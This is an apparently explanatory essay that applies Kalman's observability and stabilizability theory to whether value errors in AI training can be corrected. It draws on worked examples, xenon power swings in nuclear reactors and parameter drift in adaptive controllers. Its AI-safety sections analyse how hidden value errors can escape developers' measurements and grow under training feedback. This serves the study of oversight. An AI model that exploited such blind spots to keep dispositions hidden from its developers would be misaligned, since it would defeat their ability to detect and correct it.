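# Observability and controllability as a guide to which value errors in AI training can be corrected

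## Kalman's four notions and what they correspond to in AI training

Observability and controllability are properties of dynamical systems, meaning systems whose future condition depends only on their present condition and what acts on them from now on. A system is observable if its internal condition can be worked out from a record of its outputs, and controllable if its inputs can bring it from any condition to any other. The Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman defined both notions mathematically around 1960, and engineers have since used them to determine whether feedback (measuring a system and adjusting its inputs in response) can keep it behaving as intended. Each notion has a weaker version. A system is detectable if any part of its condition that can't be worked out from its outputs dies away by itself, and stabilizable if any part that its inputs can't change dies away by itself.

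Training an AI model is also a feedback process. Developers measure the model's loss (its average error on the training task), its rewards or its test scores, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) in response. But developers also care about which ends the model pursues. A value error is a difference between what a model is disposed to pursue and what its developers intend. It can have no effect on any of these measurements, for example when it appears only off-distribution, in situations unlike those in training or testing. For linear systems, we can use control theory to determine exactly whether feedback can correct such an error and, if not, whether the error will stay the same, fade or grow.

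### The linear system and its modes

In 1960 Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, defined the state of a system as the smallest collection of numbers that one must specify at a given moment to predict its behaviour from then on. Inputs are the quantities that an operator can change, such as the accelerator and steering wheel of a car. Outputs are those that the operator can measure directly, such as the car's speed. If everything is linear and time advances in steps, two equations describe the whole system:

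x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, a column of n numbers, u(k) is the inputs, and y(k) is the outputs. The matrix A determines how the state changes from one step to the next without intervention, B determines how the inputs affect the state, and C determines what the sensors measure. Kalman took the desired state to be zero, so x is the system's deviation from that state.

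Some states change only in size as time passes. If Av = λv for some number λ (v is then an eigenvector of A, and λ its eigenvalue), a system that starts at v and receives no input is at λv after one step and at λᵏv after k steps. Such a pattern is called a mode, and λ is its rate. With λ = 1.1 the mode grows by a tenth at each step, and engineers call it unstable. With λ = 0.9 it shrinks by a tenth at each step, and with λ = 1 it is neutral, meaning it stays the same size. Rates can also be complex numbers. The mode then oscillates, and it grows if the absolute value of λ is greater than 1. If the n rates all differ, any state is a sum of n modes, and without inputs each mode evolves independently of the others.

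### Tests for what the sensors register and the inputs reach

Kalman called a state controllable if some sequence of inputs brings it to zero in finite time, and a system completely controllable if every state is controllable. He defined observability for quantities instead of states. A weighted sum of the state variables is observable if its exact value can be worked out from outputs recorded over a finite interval, and the system is completely observable if every such sum is observable. Defining observability for quantities is convenient for AI, where nobody hopes to reconstruct billions of weights from a few test scores and the useful question is whether one particular quantity can be detected in those scores.

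Both definitions reduce to a calculation. With the inputs at zero, the first n readings are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0), …, CAⁿ⁻¹x(0). If the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, meaning n linearly independent rows, the readings determine x(0) uniquely. If the rank is lower, some nonzero state produces zeros at every reading, so it looks the same as no deviation. Readings after the first n do not help, because once a reading adds no independent row, no later one does. Known inputs do not change this, because the operator can subtract their effect.

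A system that starts at zero and receives inputs for n steps arrives at Bu(n−1) + ABu(n−2) + … + Aⁿ⁻¹Bu(0). It is therefore controllable, meaning that the inputs can reach every state, exactly when the matrix with columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B has rank n. The page *controllability and observability* on nLab, a mathematicians' wiki, gives both the controllability and observability matrices in this form. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) showed that when either matrix has rank below n, its rank is the number of dimensions that the inputs can reach or the outputs register, respectively.

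The condition on B, AB and so on was in use before it became the definition of controllability. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, dates that definition to the first half of 1959 and records that the Soviet mathematician Revaz Gamkrelidze had used the same independence condition in 1957. Gamkrelidze used it as a technical assumption to exclude awkward cases when steering a system to its target as fast as possible. Kalman had come across it in the same problem and at first tried to show that it almost always holds. The 1959 definition made it a property of the system, worth knowing whatever one wants the system to do.

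An eigenvector test identifies which mode is hidden and how fast it moves, which the rank test does not. A mode v, with Av = λv, is unobservable when Cv = 0. A system that starts at v produces the output Cλᵏv = λᵏCv at step k, which is zero however large λᵏ becomes. For inputs, the test uses a row vector w with wA = λw. If wB = 0 as well, multiplying the state equation by w gives wx(k+1) = λwx(k). The input u does not appear in this equation, so it cannot influence wx.

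Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, rewrote the system in coordinates that each give the size of one mode. He defined a mode as uncontrollable if its row in the transformed input matrix is zero, and unobservable if its column in the transformed output matrix is zero. This works when all the modes have different rates. When two modes share a rate, every combination of them is also a mode and has to be tested too. Gilbert's own example is a pair of identical systems driven by one input. The input can steer each system, but it can't affect the difference between them because it moves both equally. Vasile Popov in 1966, Vitold Belevitch in 1968 and Malo Hautus in 1969 developed the general version, which many textbooks call the Hautus test. Under this test, the system is observable if and only if no eigenvector v of A, including combinations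 of eigenvectors that share a rate, satisfies Cv = 0. To check detectability, one applies the same test only to eigenvectors whose rates are at least 1 in absolute value.

Controllability and observability are linked by duality. Replacing A with its transpose Aᵀ, B with Cᵀ, and C with Bᵀ gives a new system, the dual, which is observable exactly when the original is controllable. Kalman stated this in 1960 as the Principle of Duality, with the direction of time also reversed. Every theorem about steering a system therefore yields one about estimating its state, and an engineer who has a method for computing feedback gains can apply it to the transposed matrices to design an estimator.

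### Four parts of every linear system

Kalman in 1962 and Gilbert in 1963 proved that any linear system divides into four parts, some possibly empty: one both controllable and observable, one controllable but unobservable, one observable but uncontrollable, and one that is neither. Gilbert's proof assumes distinct rates and Kalman's does not. The observable parts can affect the unobservable ones but not vice versa, because any effect in that direction would eventually show in the outputs.

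Someone who applies inputs to a system at rest and records the outputs can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. Two systems that differ only in the other parts give identical data. Kalman's example is an electrical network with a coil and a capacitor whose values match in a certain way. Applying a voltage changes both the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge, but if the network starts at rest, the current at its terminals is proportional to the voltage, as it would be through a resistor.

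Everything hidden in that network dies away, but Kalman also described a case where it does not. An analog computer simulates equations with electrical circuits, and a careless operator may wire it with more integrators than the equations need. The extra circuitry can form a controllable but unobservable part, which can be unstable. Electrical noise disturbs this part, and the instability amplifies the disturbance while the readings stay correct. Then the hidden voltage leaves the range in which the circuits behave linearly, and the computer stops working. Gilbert wrote of "hidden instabilities" and worried about them for the same two reasons, that large hidden variables can bring neglected nonlinear couplings into play or damage the equipment.

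### What feedback can correct

The central theorem is that feedback from the outputs can stabilize a linear system exactly when the system is stabilizable and detectable. Stabilizing a system means bringing its state towards zero from any starting point.

A short argument shows that detectability is necessary. Suppose a mode v is unobservable and has rate 1.1, and the same controller runs the system twice, once from some state x and once from x + v. The outputs agree at the start, so the controller issues the same input in both runs, and one step later the states differ by 1.1v. The outputs still agree, so the inputs do too, and this repeats at every step. After k steps the states differ by 1.1ᵏv, but the two output records are identical. At most one of the runs can be heading for zero. The argument doesn't require the controller to be linear or simple. Even a controller that learns, plans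 ahead and remembers every reading will fail in at least one of the two runs if it receives only y. Exact knowledge of the starting state could replace the missing measurement, but only until the first unrecorded disturbance.

Stabilizability is necessary because the size of an uncontrollable mode obeys an equation with no inputs, and Gilbert proved that feedback doesn't change the rate at which the mode grows or decays.

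It remains to show that the two conditions are enough. *On pole assignment in multi-input controllable linear systems* (Wonham, 1967) proved that a system is controllable exactly when feedback of the full state can give it any set of rates the designer likes, provided complex rates come in conjugate pairs. The paper's corollary is that state feedback can stabilize a system if and only if its unstable modes are controllable. Wonham had already given the construction in a technical report of February 1967. One feedback loop rearranges the system so that a single combined input reaches every mode, and a second loop sets the rates. Kalman remarked in the 1968 lectures that engineers had relied on this result for three decades when designing controllers, although nobody had consciously formulated it until about 1963.

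State feedback needs the whole state, however, and the sensors supply only y. The remedy is to run a copy of the system inside the controller and correct it with the measurements:

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + L(y(k) − Cx̂(k))

The estimator updates x̂ using the system's own dynamics plus a correction proportional to the difference between measured and predicted output. Subtracting this update from the true state equation shows that the estimation error e obeys e(k+1) = (A − LC)e(k). By duality, choosing L to make this error shrink is the same problem as choosing feedback gains, and a suitable L exists exactly when the system is detectable. Kalman built an estimator of this kind in 1960, around what the paper calls an exact copy of the system's dynamics. The controller then applies u = −Kx̂, using the estimate in place of the true state. The rates of the combined system are those of A − BK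 together with those of A − LC, so K and L can be chosen independently. nLab calls this the separation principle.

### An example with two states

Let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 1.2 and 1.1, let B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 0). Written out, the system is

x₁(k+1) = 1.2x₁(k) + u(k)

x₂(k+1) = 1.1x₂(k) + u(k)

y(k) = x₁(k)

Both states are unstable, one input pushes both equally, and the sensor measures only x₁. The columns B = (1, 1) and AB = (1.2, 1.1) are independent, so the system is controllable and therefore stabilizable. It is unobservable because the rows C = (1, 0) and CA = (1.2, 0) are dependent. The hidden mode is the eigenvector v = (0, 1), for which Cv = 0. This mode is unstable, with a rate of 1.1, so the system is not detectable.

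With the feedback u = −0.7y, the visible state follows x₁(k+1) = 1.2x₁(k) − 0.7x₁(k) = 0.5x₁(k), so the visible error halves at every step. The system starts at (1, 0.01), with a large visible error and a small hidden one. The table shows the output and the hidden state over time, along with how the hidden state would have changed if its rate had been 1.0 or 0.9.

| Step | Output (visible state) | Hidden state, rate 1.1 | Hidden state, rate 1.0 | Hidden state, rate 0.9 |
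|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −1.83 | −1.35 | −0.97 |
| 10 | 0.001 | −3.00 | −1.39 | −0.60 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | −7.78 | −1.39 | −0.21 |
| 50 | 10⁻¹⁵ | −136 | −1.39 | −0.009 |

At step 50 the output is about 10⁻¹⁵, which any instrument would read as zero. The hidden state is at −136. One can solve the equations to see where this number comes from:

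x₂(k) = 0.01 × 1.1ᵏ − (7/6)(1.1ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ)

The first term is the original hidden error growing at its own rate, and it reaches only 1.17 by step 50. The rest comes from the corrections. Each correction that lowered the visible state also lowered the hidden state, and the instability kept multiplying this effect after the corrections had nearly ended by step 10. The feedback left the hidden error about 116 times as large as it would have been without it, and with the opposite sign.

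With a rate of 0.9, the same corrections do the same harm at first. The hidden state reaches −1.05 at step 3, further from zero than the visible state ever gets, and then decays without anyone noticing it. This version of the system is detectable, and the crude rule u = −0.7y stabilizes it.

A mode with a rate of exactly 1, a neutral mode, lies between the two. The corrections push the hidden state to −1.39 and then stop, and it stays there. But real systems are noisy. Suppose a random disturbance with standard deviation 0.1 hits each of the two states at every step. Disturbances to a neutral mode don't decay, so they accumulate, and the spread of the hidden state grows as the square root of time, reaching about 1.7 after 100 steps and about 17 after 10,000. The hidden state's own noise would produce spreads of only 1 and 10. The rest comes from the feedback, which responds to noise in the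 visible state and moves the hidden state each time it does. Under the same noise, the spread of a hidden mode with rate 0.9 levels off at about 0.38. A steady push is worse for a neutral mode than random noise, because it moves the mode in proportion to time rather than to its square root.

So an unobservable mode is not necessarily dangerous. It drifts without bound only if it is unstable, or if it is neutral and something disturbs it. The disturbance can come from within the system, as the −1.39 shows.

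In this example, the single input can correct the hidden error, but the controller can't observe that error. With a second sensor, for x₂, and everything else unchanged, the rule u = −4.9x₁ + 3.6x₂ sets both rates to 0.5. From the same start, x₁ swings to about −3.9 and x₂ to about −4.9, and by step 20 both are within 0.0002 of zero.

### Observability comes in degrees

An exact zero in Cv is a special case, and a sensor chosen at random would almost never produce one. In practice most modes leave some trace, and what counts is how strong it is compared with the noise. The observability Gramian measures this. Over N steps it is the matrix

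W = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + … + (Aᵀ)ᴺ⁻¹CᵀCAᴺ⁻¹

and for a system that starts at x and receives no input, the number xᵀWx equals the sum of the squared outputs. A state with xᵀWx = 0 is unobservable. If the number is tiny but positive, the state passes the rank test and is nevertheless hard to detect. Kalman worked with the continuous-time version, an integral in place of the sum, and used its rank to count the observable dimensions. Its eigenvalues contain the finer information. An analogous matrix built from A and B measures how much input it takes to reach a given state.

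If the sensor in the example also picks up a thousandth of the hidden state, so that C = (1, 0.001), the system becomes observable, and by the central theorem feedback can stabilize it. Over ten readings, though, a unit of visible error adds about 85 to the sum of the squared readings, while a unit of hidden error adds about 0.00003. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.01, an observer who knew the visible state exactly could estimate the initial hidden state only to within about ±1.9. An observer who had to estimate both states from the same readings could get only to within about ±9, because the states grow at similar rates, 1.2 and 1.1, and the visible state's much larger effect on the readings is hard to separate from the hidden state's.

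Time makes hidden errors easier to measure, in a way that depends on their rate. An unstable mode eventually outgrows the noise. A hidden error of one unit with rate 1.1 reaches this sensor's noise level after about 25 steps, by which time the error is more than ten units. A neutral mode doesn't grow, so measuring it requires averaging many readings. If the visible state is known, 10,000 readings would determine a neutral mode to within ±0.1, provided that nothing disturbs it in the meantime.

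The timing of measurements can also weaken observability. Kalman considered a system with two natural oscillations, one at twice the frequency of the other, and a controller that acts and measures only at fixed intervals. If the interval equals the period of the slower oscillation, both oscillations are back where they began at every reading, and the sampled response to the input is always zero. If the interval is close to that period, the response is not quite zero, but small numerical errors greatly affect any model of the system inferred from it. A very regular testing schedule can have this defect even if every test is accurate.

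Decay is also a matter of degree. A hidden mode with rate 0.999 meets the definition of detectability, but it takes about 700 steps to shrink by half. Noise accumulates in it to 22 times the size of a single disturbance, and under a steady push it settles at 1,000 times the push applied at each step. Whether that is safe depends on how large a hidden error one can tolerate, which the matrices don't determine.

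### The same terms in AI training

| Term | In the linear system | In AI training |
|---|---|---|
| State | x, everything now that affects the future | The weights and the optimizer's memory, such as its running averages of past gradients |
| Input | u, what the controller can change | Training data, rewards, gradient updates, direct edits to the weights |
| Output | y, what the controller receives | Loss, reward, evaluation scores |
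| Mode | An eigenvector v with its rate λ | A pattern in the weights, and the disposition it produces, that grows, persists or decays at its own rate as training goes on |

The matrix C corresponds to the choice of tests, which developers can change more easily than an engineer can fit a new sensor to a reactor. A new evaluation may expose a disposition that had no effect on the results of the old ones. The matrix B corresponds to the effects of an update, including unintended ones. An update typically changes many weights at once, so training can easily produce the situation in the example, where a single input pushes a visible and a hidden state together.

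The matrix A needs the most care in this comparison. Weights do not change between updates, so if one counts the updates as inputs, A is the identity matrix for the weights and every mode is neutral. One can also count the training algorithm as part of the system. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Near a minimum of the loss, with step size η, it turns a small deviation x into (I − ηH)x, where the matrix H describes the curvature of the loss. In a direction v where the loss is flat, Hv = 0, so the rate is again exactly 1 and, to this approximation, a deviation along v does not affect the loss. Strictly speaking, a model with flat directions is therefore not detectable from its loss, because these neutral modes do not decay, though they also do not grow unless something pushes them.

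Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and so gives a flat direction a rate below 1. With a step size of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the rate is 0.99999, and a deviation takes about 69,000 steps to halve. Engineers call this kind of pull leakage, and they added it to adaptive controllers to stop parameter drift. A rate above 1 would require a disposition to strengthen itself, for instance if a model were trained on its own outputs and this strengthened the disposition that shaped them.

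Two of Kalman's assumptions do not carry over to AI training. The first is that the desired state is known and equal to zero. Nobody can write down the weights that correspond to the intended values, and weight decay pulls towards small weights regardless of the values they produce. A hidden mode in a trained model may therefore be stable but settle in the wrong place. The second assumption is linearity, which is the source of one of the main objections to the analogy. Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about nonlinear problems of this kind. Robert Hermann and Arthur Krener extended observability and controllability to nonlinear systems in 1977, but in those systems both properties generally depend on the current state, so a direction in the weights that is flat and harmless at one point in training can be steep or visible at another.

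## Nuclear reactors whose total power is steady while local power swings

In a large nuclear reactor, power can rise in one half of the core while it falls by the same amount in the other, and the pattern can reverse some hours later. The total stays steady throughout. Engineers call these swings xenon oscillations, after the gas that causes them. They can damage the fuel where the power is high, and an operator who reads only the total can barely detect them. Whether they grow or die out depends on the core's design, the power level it runs at and how much of its fuel it has used.

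### How xenon moves power around the core

A reactor produces heat by fission, in which neutrons split uranium nuclei, releasing energy and more neutrons. Local power is proportional to the neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing a given area each second, so anything that absorbs neutrons in one region lowers the power there. Xenon-135 absorbs them extremely well. *Xenon-135 Response to Reactor Power Changes* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy (DOE) training handbook, attributes 95% of it to the decay of iodine-135, another fission product. The half-lives are 6.6 hours for the iodine and 9.1 hours for the xenon, according to the reference page *Effect of Xenon Oscillations*. Xenon-135 also disappears when it absorbs a neutron. Its production therefore depends on the flux over the past several hours, while its destruction depends mostly on the current flux.

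This delay makes the swing possible. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), from the same handbook, divides the process into four steps:

1. A disturbance, such as the movement of a control rod, raises the flux slightly in, say, the upper half of the core and lowers it in the lower half.
2. In the upper half, the extra neutrons destroy xenon faster, which leaves more neutrons and raises the flux further. In the lower half, fewer neutrons destroy xenon while iodine from earlier goes on decaying into it, so xenon accumulates and the flux falls further.
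3. The upper half has meanwhile been producing extra iodine. After several hours, enough of it is decaying into xenon to reverse the trend, and the flux there falls. The lower half has produced little iodine, so it runs short of xenon and its flux rises.
4. The halves have now exchanged roles, and the cycle repeats.

According to DOE, local power can change by a factor of three or more with little change in the total. DOE gives a period of about 15 hours for these swings, while Pedersen (2023), in *Predicting Xenon Oscillations in PWRs using Intrusive Reduced Order Modelling*, gives a range of 15 to 30 hours. A small disturbance can start them. Menor and Hor (2026), in *Simulation of xenon-induced oscillation in a 1400 MWe pressurized water reactor*, found that lowering the power by 1.4% was enough to redistribute the xenon significantly.

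### When the swing grows

Henry and Germann (1957), in *Oscillations in the Power Distribution within a Reactor*, used a very simple model to show that the instability needs a large enough core and a high enough power density. A model with just two halves is enough to see why. Let i, x and p be the fractions by which iodine, xenon and power in the upper half exceed their normal levels, with the lower half below normal by the same fractions. Ignoring the little xenon that comes directly from fission, small swings obey

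di/dt = 0.105(p − i)

dx/dt = (0.076 + r)(i − x) − rp

p = −gx

with time in hours. The numbers 0.105 and 0.076 are the decay rates of iodine and xenon, and r is the rate at which neutrons destroy xenon at the normal flux. The number g measures how strongly power shifts away from the half that has more xenon. Substituting the third equation into the other two leaves a linear system with state (i, x), and its swings grow exactly when

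g > 1 + 0.181/r

where 0.181 is the sum of the two decay rates.

Higher power density raises r. The reference page *Spatial Xenon Oscillations* gives 10¹³ neutrons per square centimetre per second as the flux needed to sustain a significant swing, and about three times that as typical of a pressurized water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor. At the lower flux, r is about 0.09 and the swing grows only if g is above 2.9. At the typical flux, r is about 0.28 and the threshold for g falls to 1.65. The size of the core affects g. In a small core, neutrons from each half readily reach the other and even out the flux, whereas the halves of a large core behave almost like separate reactors.

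Temperature also affects g, because in most power reactors the chain reaction weakens as the core heats up, which counteracts any local rise in power. DOE mentions damping xenon oscillations as one reason to design reactors this way. At the threshold where oscillations start to grow, their period in the two-half model is 28 to 31 hours for the fluxes above and about 18 hours for a flux of 10¹⁴. These periods cover most of Pedersen's range.

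Randall (1972), at the Savannah River Laboratory, modeled the flux as varying continuously along one dimension and solved the linearized equations to find the threshold flux, the period and whether an oscillation grows or decays. In linear equations a growing oscillation has no maximum size, but in a real core it eventually stops growing. *Nonlinear Effects in Xenon Spatial Oscillations*, a 1961 paper from Westinghouse's Bettis laboratory, derives a formula for the size at which this happens.

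### What a reading of total power leaves out

The state of the two-half core consists of four numbers, the amounts of iodine and xenon in each half. During a swing, power is above normal by p in the upper half and below normal by p in the lower. An instrument that measures total power therefore shows a deviation of p − p = 0, however large p becomes, so the swing meets the condition Cv = 0 of the eigenvector test. If g is also above its threshold, this hidden mode is unstable, and by the stabilization theorem no controller that receives only total power can be relied on to stop it.

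The opposite power changes in the two halves of the core cancel exactly only if the halves are alike and the swing is small. A real core is not perfectly symmetrical, so some trace of the swing remains in the total power, or in the control rod movements that hold the total steady.

Controlling total power can make local power swings worse. *Control of Xenon Spatial Oscillations*, a study at Brookhaven National Laboratory, examined dead-band control, in which the controller acts only when a deviation exceeds a set width. The controller destabilized the distribution of power if the band was too narrow. A band of plus or minus 5% was wide enough to prevent this, even for large changes in power demand. A controller that reacts to smaller errors can therefore do more harm to what it doesn't measure, much as the corrections in the two-state example drove its hidden state away from zero.

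### Measurements at Rochester

Lee, Jones and colleagues (1971) report in *Axial Xenon Transient Tests at the Rochester Gas and Electric Reactor* that the first measurements of this kind at a commercial plant took place in 1969 at Connecticut Yankee. They then ran two tests on the 12-foot-high core of the Rochester reactor in New York State. In the first, operators pushed a group of control rods further into the core for four hours, withdrew them and did not intervene in the swing that followed. Total power stayed constant at about 85% of the maximum.

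The engineers tracked the axial offset, which is the upper half's power minus the lower half's, as a percentage of the total. They fitted it with an oscillation whose amplitude changes as eᵇᵗ and called b the stability index. The swing decays when b is negative. For time steps of one hour, eᵇ is the absolute value of the mode's rate λ, so an index of −0.041 gives |λ| = 0.96 and an index of −0.014 gives |λ| = 0.986. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the measured values.

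| Test | Fuel burnup (megawatt-days per ton) | Stability index (per hour) | Period (hours) | Time to halve (hours) | Each swing relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Yankee, 1969 | 9,290 | −0.049 | 30.0 | 14 | 23% |
| Rochester, May 1970 | 1,550 | −0.041 | 32.4 | 17 | 26% |
| Rochester, February 1971 | 7,700 | −0.014 | 27.2 | 50 | 68% |

The swing decayed in all three tests, so each core met the definition of detectability even for an operator who could read only the total power. But at Rochester the margin shrank by two-thirds in nine months. The engineers saw the slower decay while preparing the second test. Operators had moved some rods to the middle of the core five days earlier, and the resulting swing had still not died out. At the measured decay rate, about a fifth of it would have remained. The engineers started a larger swing on top of it and analysed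 the sum, which in a linear system decays at the same rate as its parts.

Lee and colleagues traced the change to the fuel. As it burned, the power spread more evenly over the height of the core, which by their calculations raised the index by 0.035. A change in how the cooling water responded to temperature added another 0.01. The fuel also began to absorb more neutrons when hot, which lowered the index by 0.02. The net increase of 0.025 is close to the measured 0.027. When they repeated the calculation for the older core without the stabilizing change in neutron absorption, the index was +0.017, which means a growing swing. The reactor's matrix A thus changes slowly over the life of its fuel, so a hidden mode may not stay safe from one year to the next.

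Connecticut Yankee was more stable even though its fuel was more heavily used. Its core was two feet shorter, which fits the theory, but the metal around its fuel was also different. A second test method there gave an index of −0.20, so these figures depend on the method used.

### Detectors for each half and rods that act on one region

Most pressurized water reactors have separate detectors for the upper and lower halves of the core. In the model, these add the measurement p, which makes the up-and-down swing observable. Because p = −gx, one reading determines the xenon difference x, and the rate at which the readings change then determines the iodine difference i.

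Other patterns may still be hidden. A single pair of detectors, one above the other, can miss a side-to-side swing if the pair stands midway between the two sides of the core. The axial offset also cancels any pattern that is the same above and below the middle, such as high power in the centre with low power at both ends. Lee and colleagues used this cancellation to isolate the swing they wanted to measure. They also mapped the flux at intervals with instruments inside the core, and in the second test they calibrated the outside detectors against these maps. One purpose of that test was to check that the outside detectors still worked with partly used fuel, and they did.

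Measuring the swing helps little without an input that affects it. Operators can adjust these reactors' power by changing the amount of boron, a neutron absorber, in the cooling water. Boron acts on both halves equally, like the shared input in Gilbert's pair of identical systems, so it can change the total but not p. An absorber that acts on one half more than the other changes the third equation to p = −gx + u. The input u then enters the equations for i and x through B = (0.105, −r), and the columns B and AB are independent for every positive r and g, so the swing is now also controllable.

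At Rochester, this input came from part-length rods, which absorb neutrons along only part of their length. Raising or lowering them moves the absorption from one half of the core to the other. Lee and colleagues had planned to start a swing and then suppress it, but a water pump problem forced a sudden power reduction that started a severe swing instead. They withdrew the part-length rods to make the test harder and brought the power back to 85%. The automatic control, which measured total power, kept it from rising further by pushing the ordinary rods into the top of the core. This enlarged the swing, and the axial offset went from −9% to −15% within about 45 minutes.

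Operators then lowered the part-length rods by hand. While the rods were in the upper half of the core, they made the imbalance worse, and the offset reached −23%. Once lower, they shifted power back toward the top, and about an hour later the offset was zero. It stayed close to zero for the remaining 24 hours, apart from an excursion to −6% during another drop in load. A simulation showed that the rods had to keep making small movements throughout, because the iodine and xenon were still unevenly distributed even with the offset near zero. Without the rods, the swing would have started again.

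A drawback of the rods was that they flattened the distribution of power when left in the middle of the core. In the calculations for the older fuel, this moved the index from −0.028 to −0.006, so a swing would take nearly five days to halve instead of one.

Engineers could choose these detectors and rods because they already knew which pattern to look for. Henry and Germann had analysed the instability 12 years before the Connecticut Yankee tests, and Graves (1970) described practical experience in controlling it at the Savannah River and Shippingport reactors. Developers of AI models have no comparable equations for predicting what a value error would look like.

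### General Design Criterion 12

US regulations address such oscillations in Criterion 12 of the General Design Criteria (Code of Federal Regulations, Title 10, Part 50, Appendix A). The reactor core and its cooling, control and protection systems must be designed so that power oscillations that could push the fuel beyond its design limits "are not possible or can be reliably and readily detected and suppressed". Because the requirement includes the control system, one that enlarges a swing counts against the design.

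The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed changes to its reactor licensing rules in July 2026. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the changes would let applicants justify departures from the General Design Criteria within a licence application instead of requesting separate exemptions. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

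Criterion 12 offers nearly the same choice as the stabilization theorem, under which a mode must either decay by itself or be both observable and controllable. A designer can make the oscillation decay by changing A, for example with a smaller core or a stronger temperature effect. The alternative is to change C and B, using detectors that register the oscillation and rods that act on it. The criterion also applies to oscillations with other causes, such as the waves of varying density in the cooling water that can make the power oscillate in boiling water reactors. According to NRC training material on these reactors, the main safety concern in normal operation is the ability to detect and suppress such oscillations before they threaten the fuel.

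But the rule sets limits on the fuel, whereas the theorem concerns long-run behavior. A growing swing that levels off at a harmless size would satisfy the rule but count as a failure under the theorem, and a decaying swing can break the rule if it starts out large enough. The Rochester core was stable in both tests, yet at full power an axial offset beyond 22% in either direction would have triggered an automatic cut in the turbine's load, so the engineers kept the second test within 15%. The words "reliably and readily" also require accuracy and speed, which the theorem does not. Operators can meet this requirement fairly easily in a xenon oscillation because they have hours to notice the swing and move the rods.

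## Adaptive controllers whose parameters drifted while their errors shrank

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while it runs, in whatever direction reduces a measured error, whereas a reactor's control system follows rules its designers fix in advance. This makes the adaptive controller the closest thing in engineering to an AI model in training. In the early 1980s, engineers found that these parameters can keep moving away from their correct values while the measured error looks steady or even goes to zero.

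### Gradient descent in a control loop

Much of the early work on adaptive control was for autopilots, because high-performance aircraft fly under such varied conditions that no fixed setting suits all of them. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed what became known as the MIT rule. Their controller compares the system's output with that of a reference model and adjusts its own parameters by gradient descent on the squared difference. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) notes that researchers in pattern recognition were using similar gradient rules in the same years. One result was Bernard Widrow's Adaline, a forerunner of today's neural networks.

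The simplest version estimates θ*, a column of unknown parameters, in the relation y = φᵀθ*. Here y is a measured output and φ is a column of signals that the controller also measures. If the current estimates are θ, the measured error is e = y − φᵀθ, and gradient descent on ½e² gives

dθ/dt = γφe

where γ is the learning rate. Let p = θ − θ* be the parameter error. Then e = −φᵀp, and so

dp/dt = −γφφᵀp

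Suppose that some direction v satisfies φᵀv = 0 at all times. Adding v to the estimates does not change e, so an error along v does not affect the measurements. The update is always a multiple of φ, so it has no component along v, and any initial error in that direction stays constant. In Kalman's terms, v is a neutral mode that is both unobservable and uncontrollable.

The measured error still shrinks. The squared length of p changes at the rate −2γe², so p never grows, and the integral of e² over all time cannot exceed |p(0)|²/2γ. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) states the corresponding theorem for controllers of dynamic systems. Both errors stay bounded, and the measured error goes to zero if the signals in φ are bounded, but the theorem does not guarantee that the parameter error goes to zero. Annaswamy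 and Fradkov regard this as useful, because a controller can keep a system on course before it learns the true parameters, or even if it never does. It is less welcome to someone worried about value errors, who wants to know what behavior the parameters would produce in new situations.

### Persistent excitation

Parameter errors in every direction die away if the signals vary enough. The signal φ is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

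∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI, with τ running from t to t + T

The inequality means that for every direction v of length 1, the integral of (φᵀv)² over the window is at least α. So a parameter error of a given size has at least a minimum effect on the measured error in every window, whatever its direction. The integral of φφᵀ over the window is an observability Gramian in which the state is the parameter error and φᵀ is the output matrix. At any single moment, φφᵀ has rank 1, so the measured error depends only on the component of the parameter error along φ. The other components affect the measured error only if φ changes direction over time.

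With φ = (sin t, cos t), the integral of φφᵀ over a window of 2π is πI, so the signal is persistently exciting. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the contrasting example φ = (sin t, −sin t). Here one component is always the negative of the other, so the output depends only on the difference between the two parameters. If their true values are 3 and 1, estimates of 5 and 3 fit every reading. The paper's algorithm identifies the excited directions as it runs. Without noise, its estimates converge exponentially to the true values in those directions, but the data don't determine the values in the other directions.

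For a neural network, φ corresponds to the gradient of an output with respect to the weights. Each scalar output on each training example supplies one such gradient, so a network with more weights than gradients must have unexcited directions, at least to a linear approximation. An input unlike those in training can have a gradient that points partly along one of these directions, and a weight error in that direction, which had no effect on the training loss, then affects the output.

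### A parameter that diverges while its error vanishes

An error in a completely unexcited direction does not drift under the gradient rule, because the updates never touch it. Drift occurs where the excitation is weak but not zero and something disturbs the measurements. If y = φᵀθ* + d, where d is a disturbance, the parameter error obeys

dp/dt = −γφφᵀp + γφd

The corrective term contains φ twice and the disturbance term contains it once, so the correction weakens faster than the disturbance as φ shrinks.

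An example with one parameter shows how far this can go. Let the true value be 2 and the learning rate 1, and let the input and disturbance be

u = (1+t)^(−1/2)

d = (1+t)^(−1/4) × [5/4 − 2(1+t)^(−1/4)]

Both go to zero. The second part of d equals −2u, so it cancels the true signal in y = 2u + d and leaves y = (5/4)(1+t)^(−1/4). The update rule is dθ/dt = u(y − θu). If θ starts at 1, the solution is

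θ = (1+t)^(1/4)

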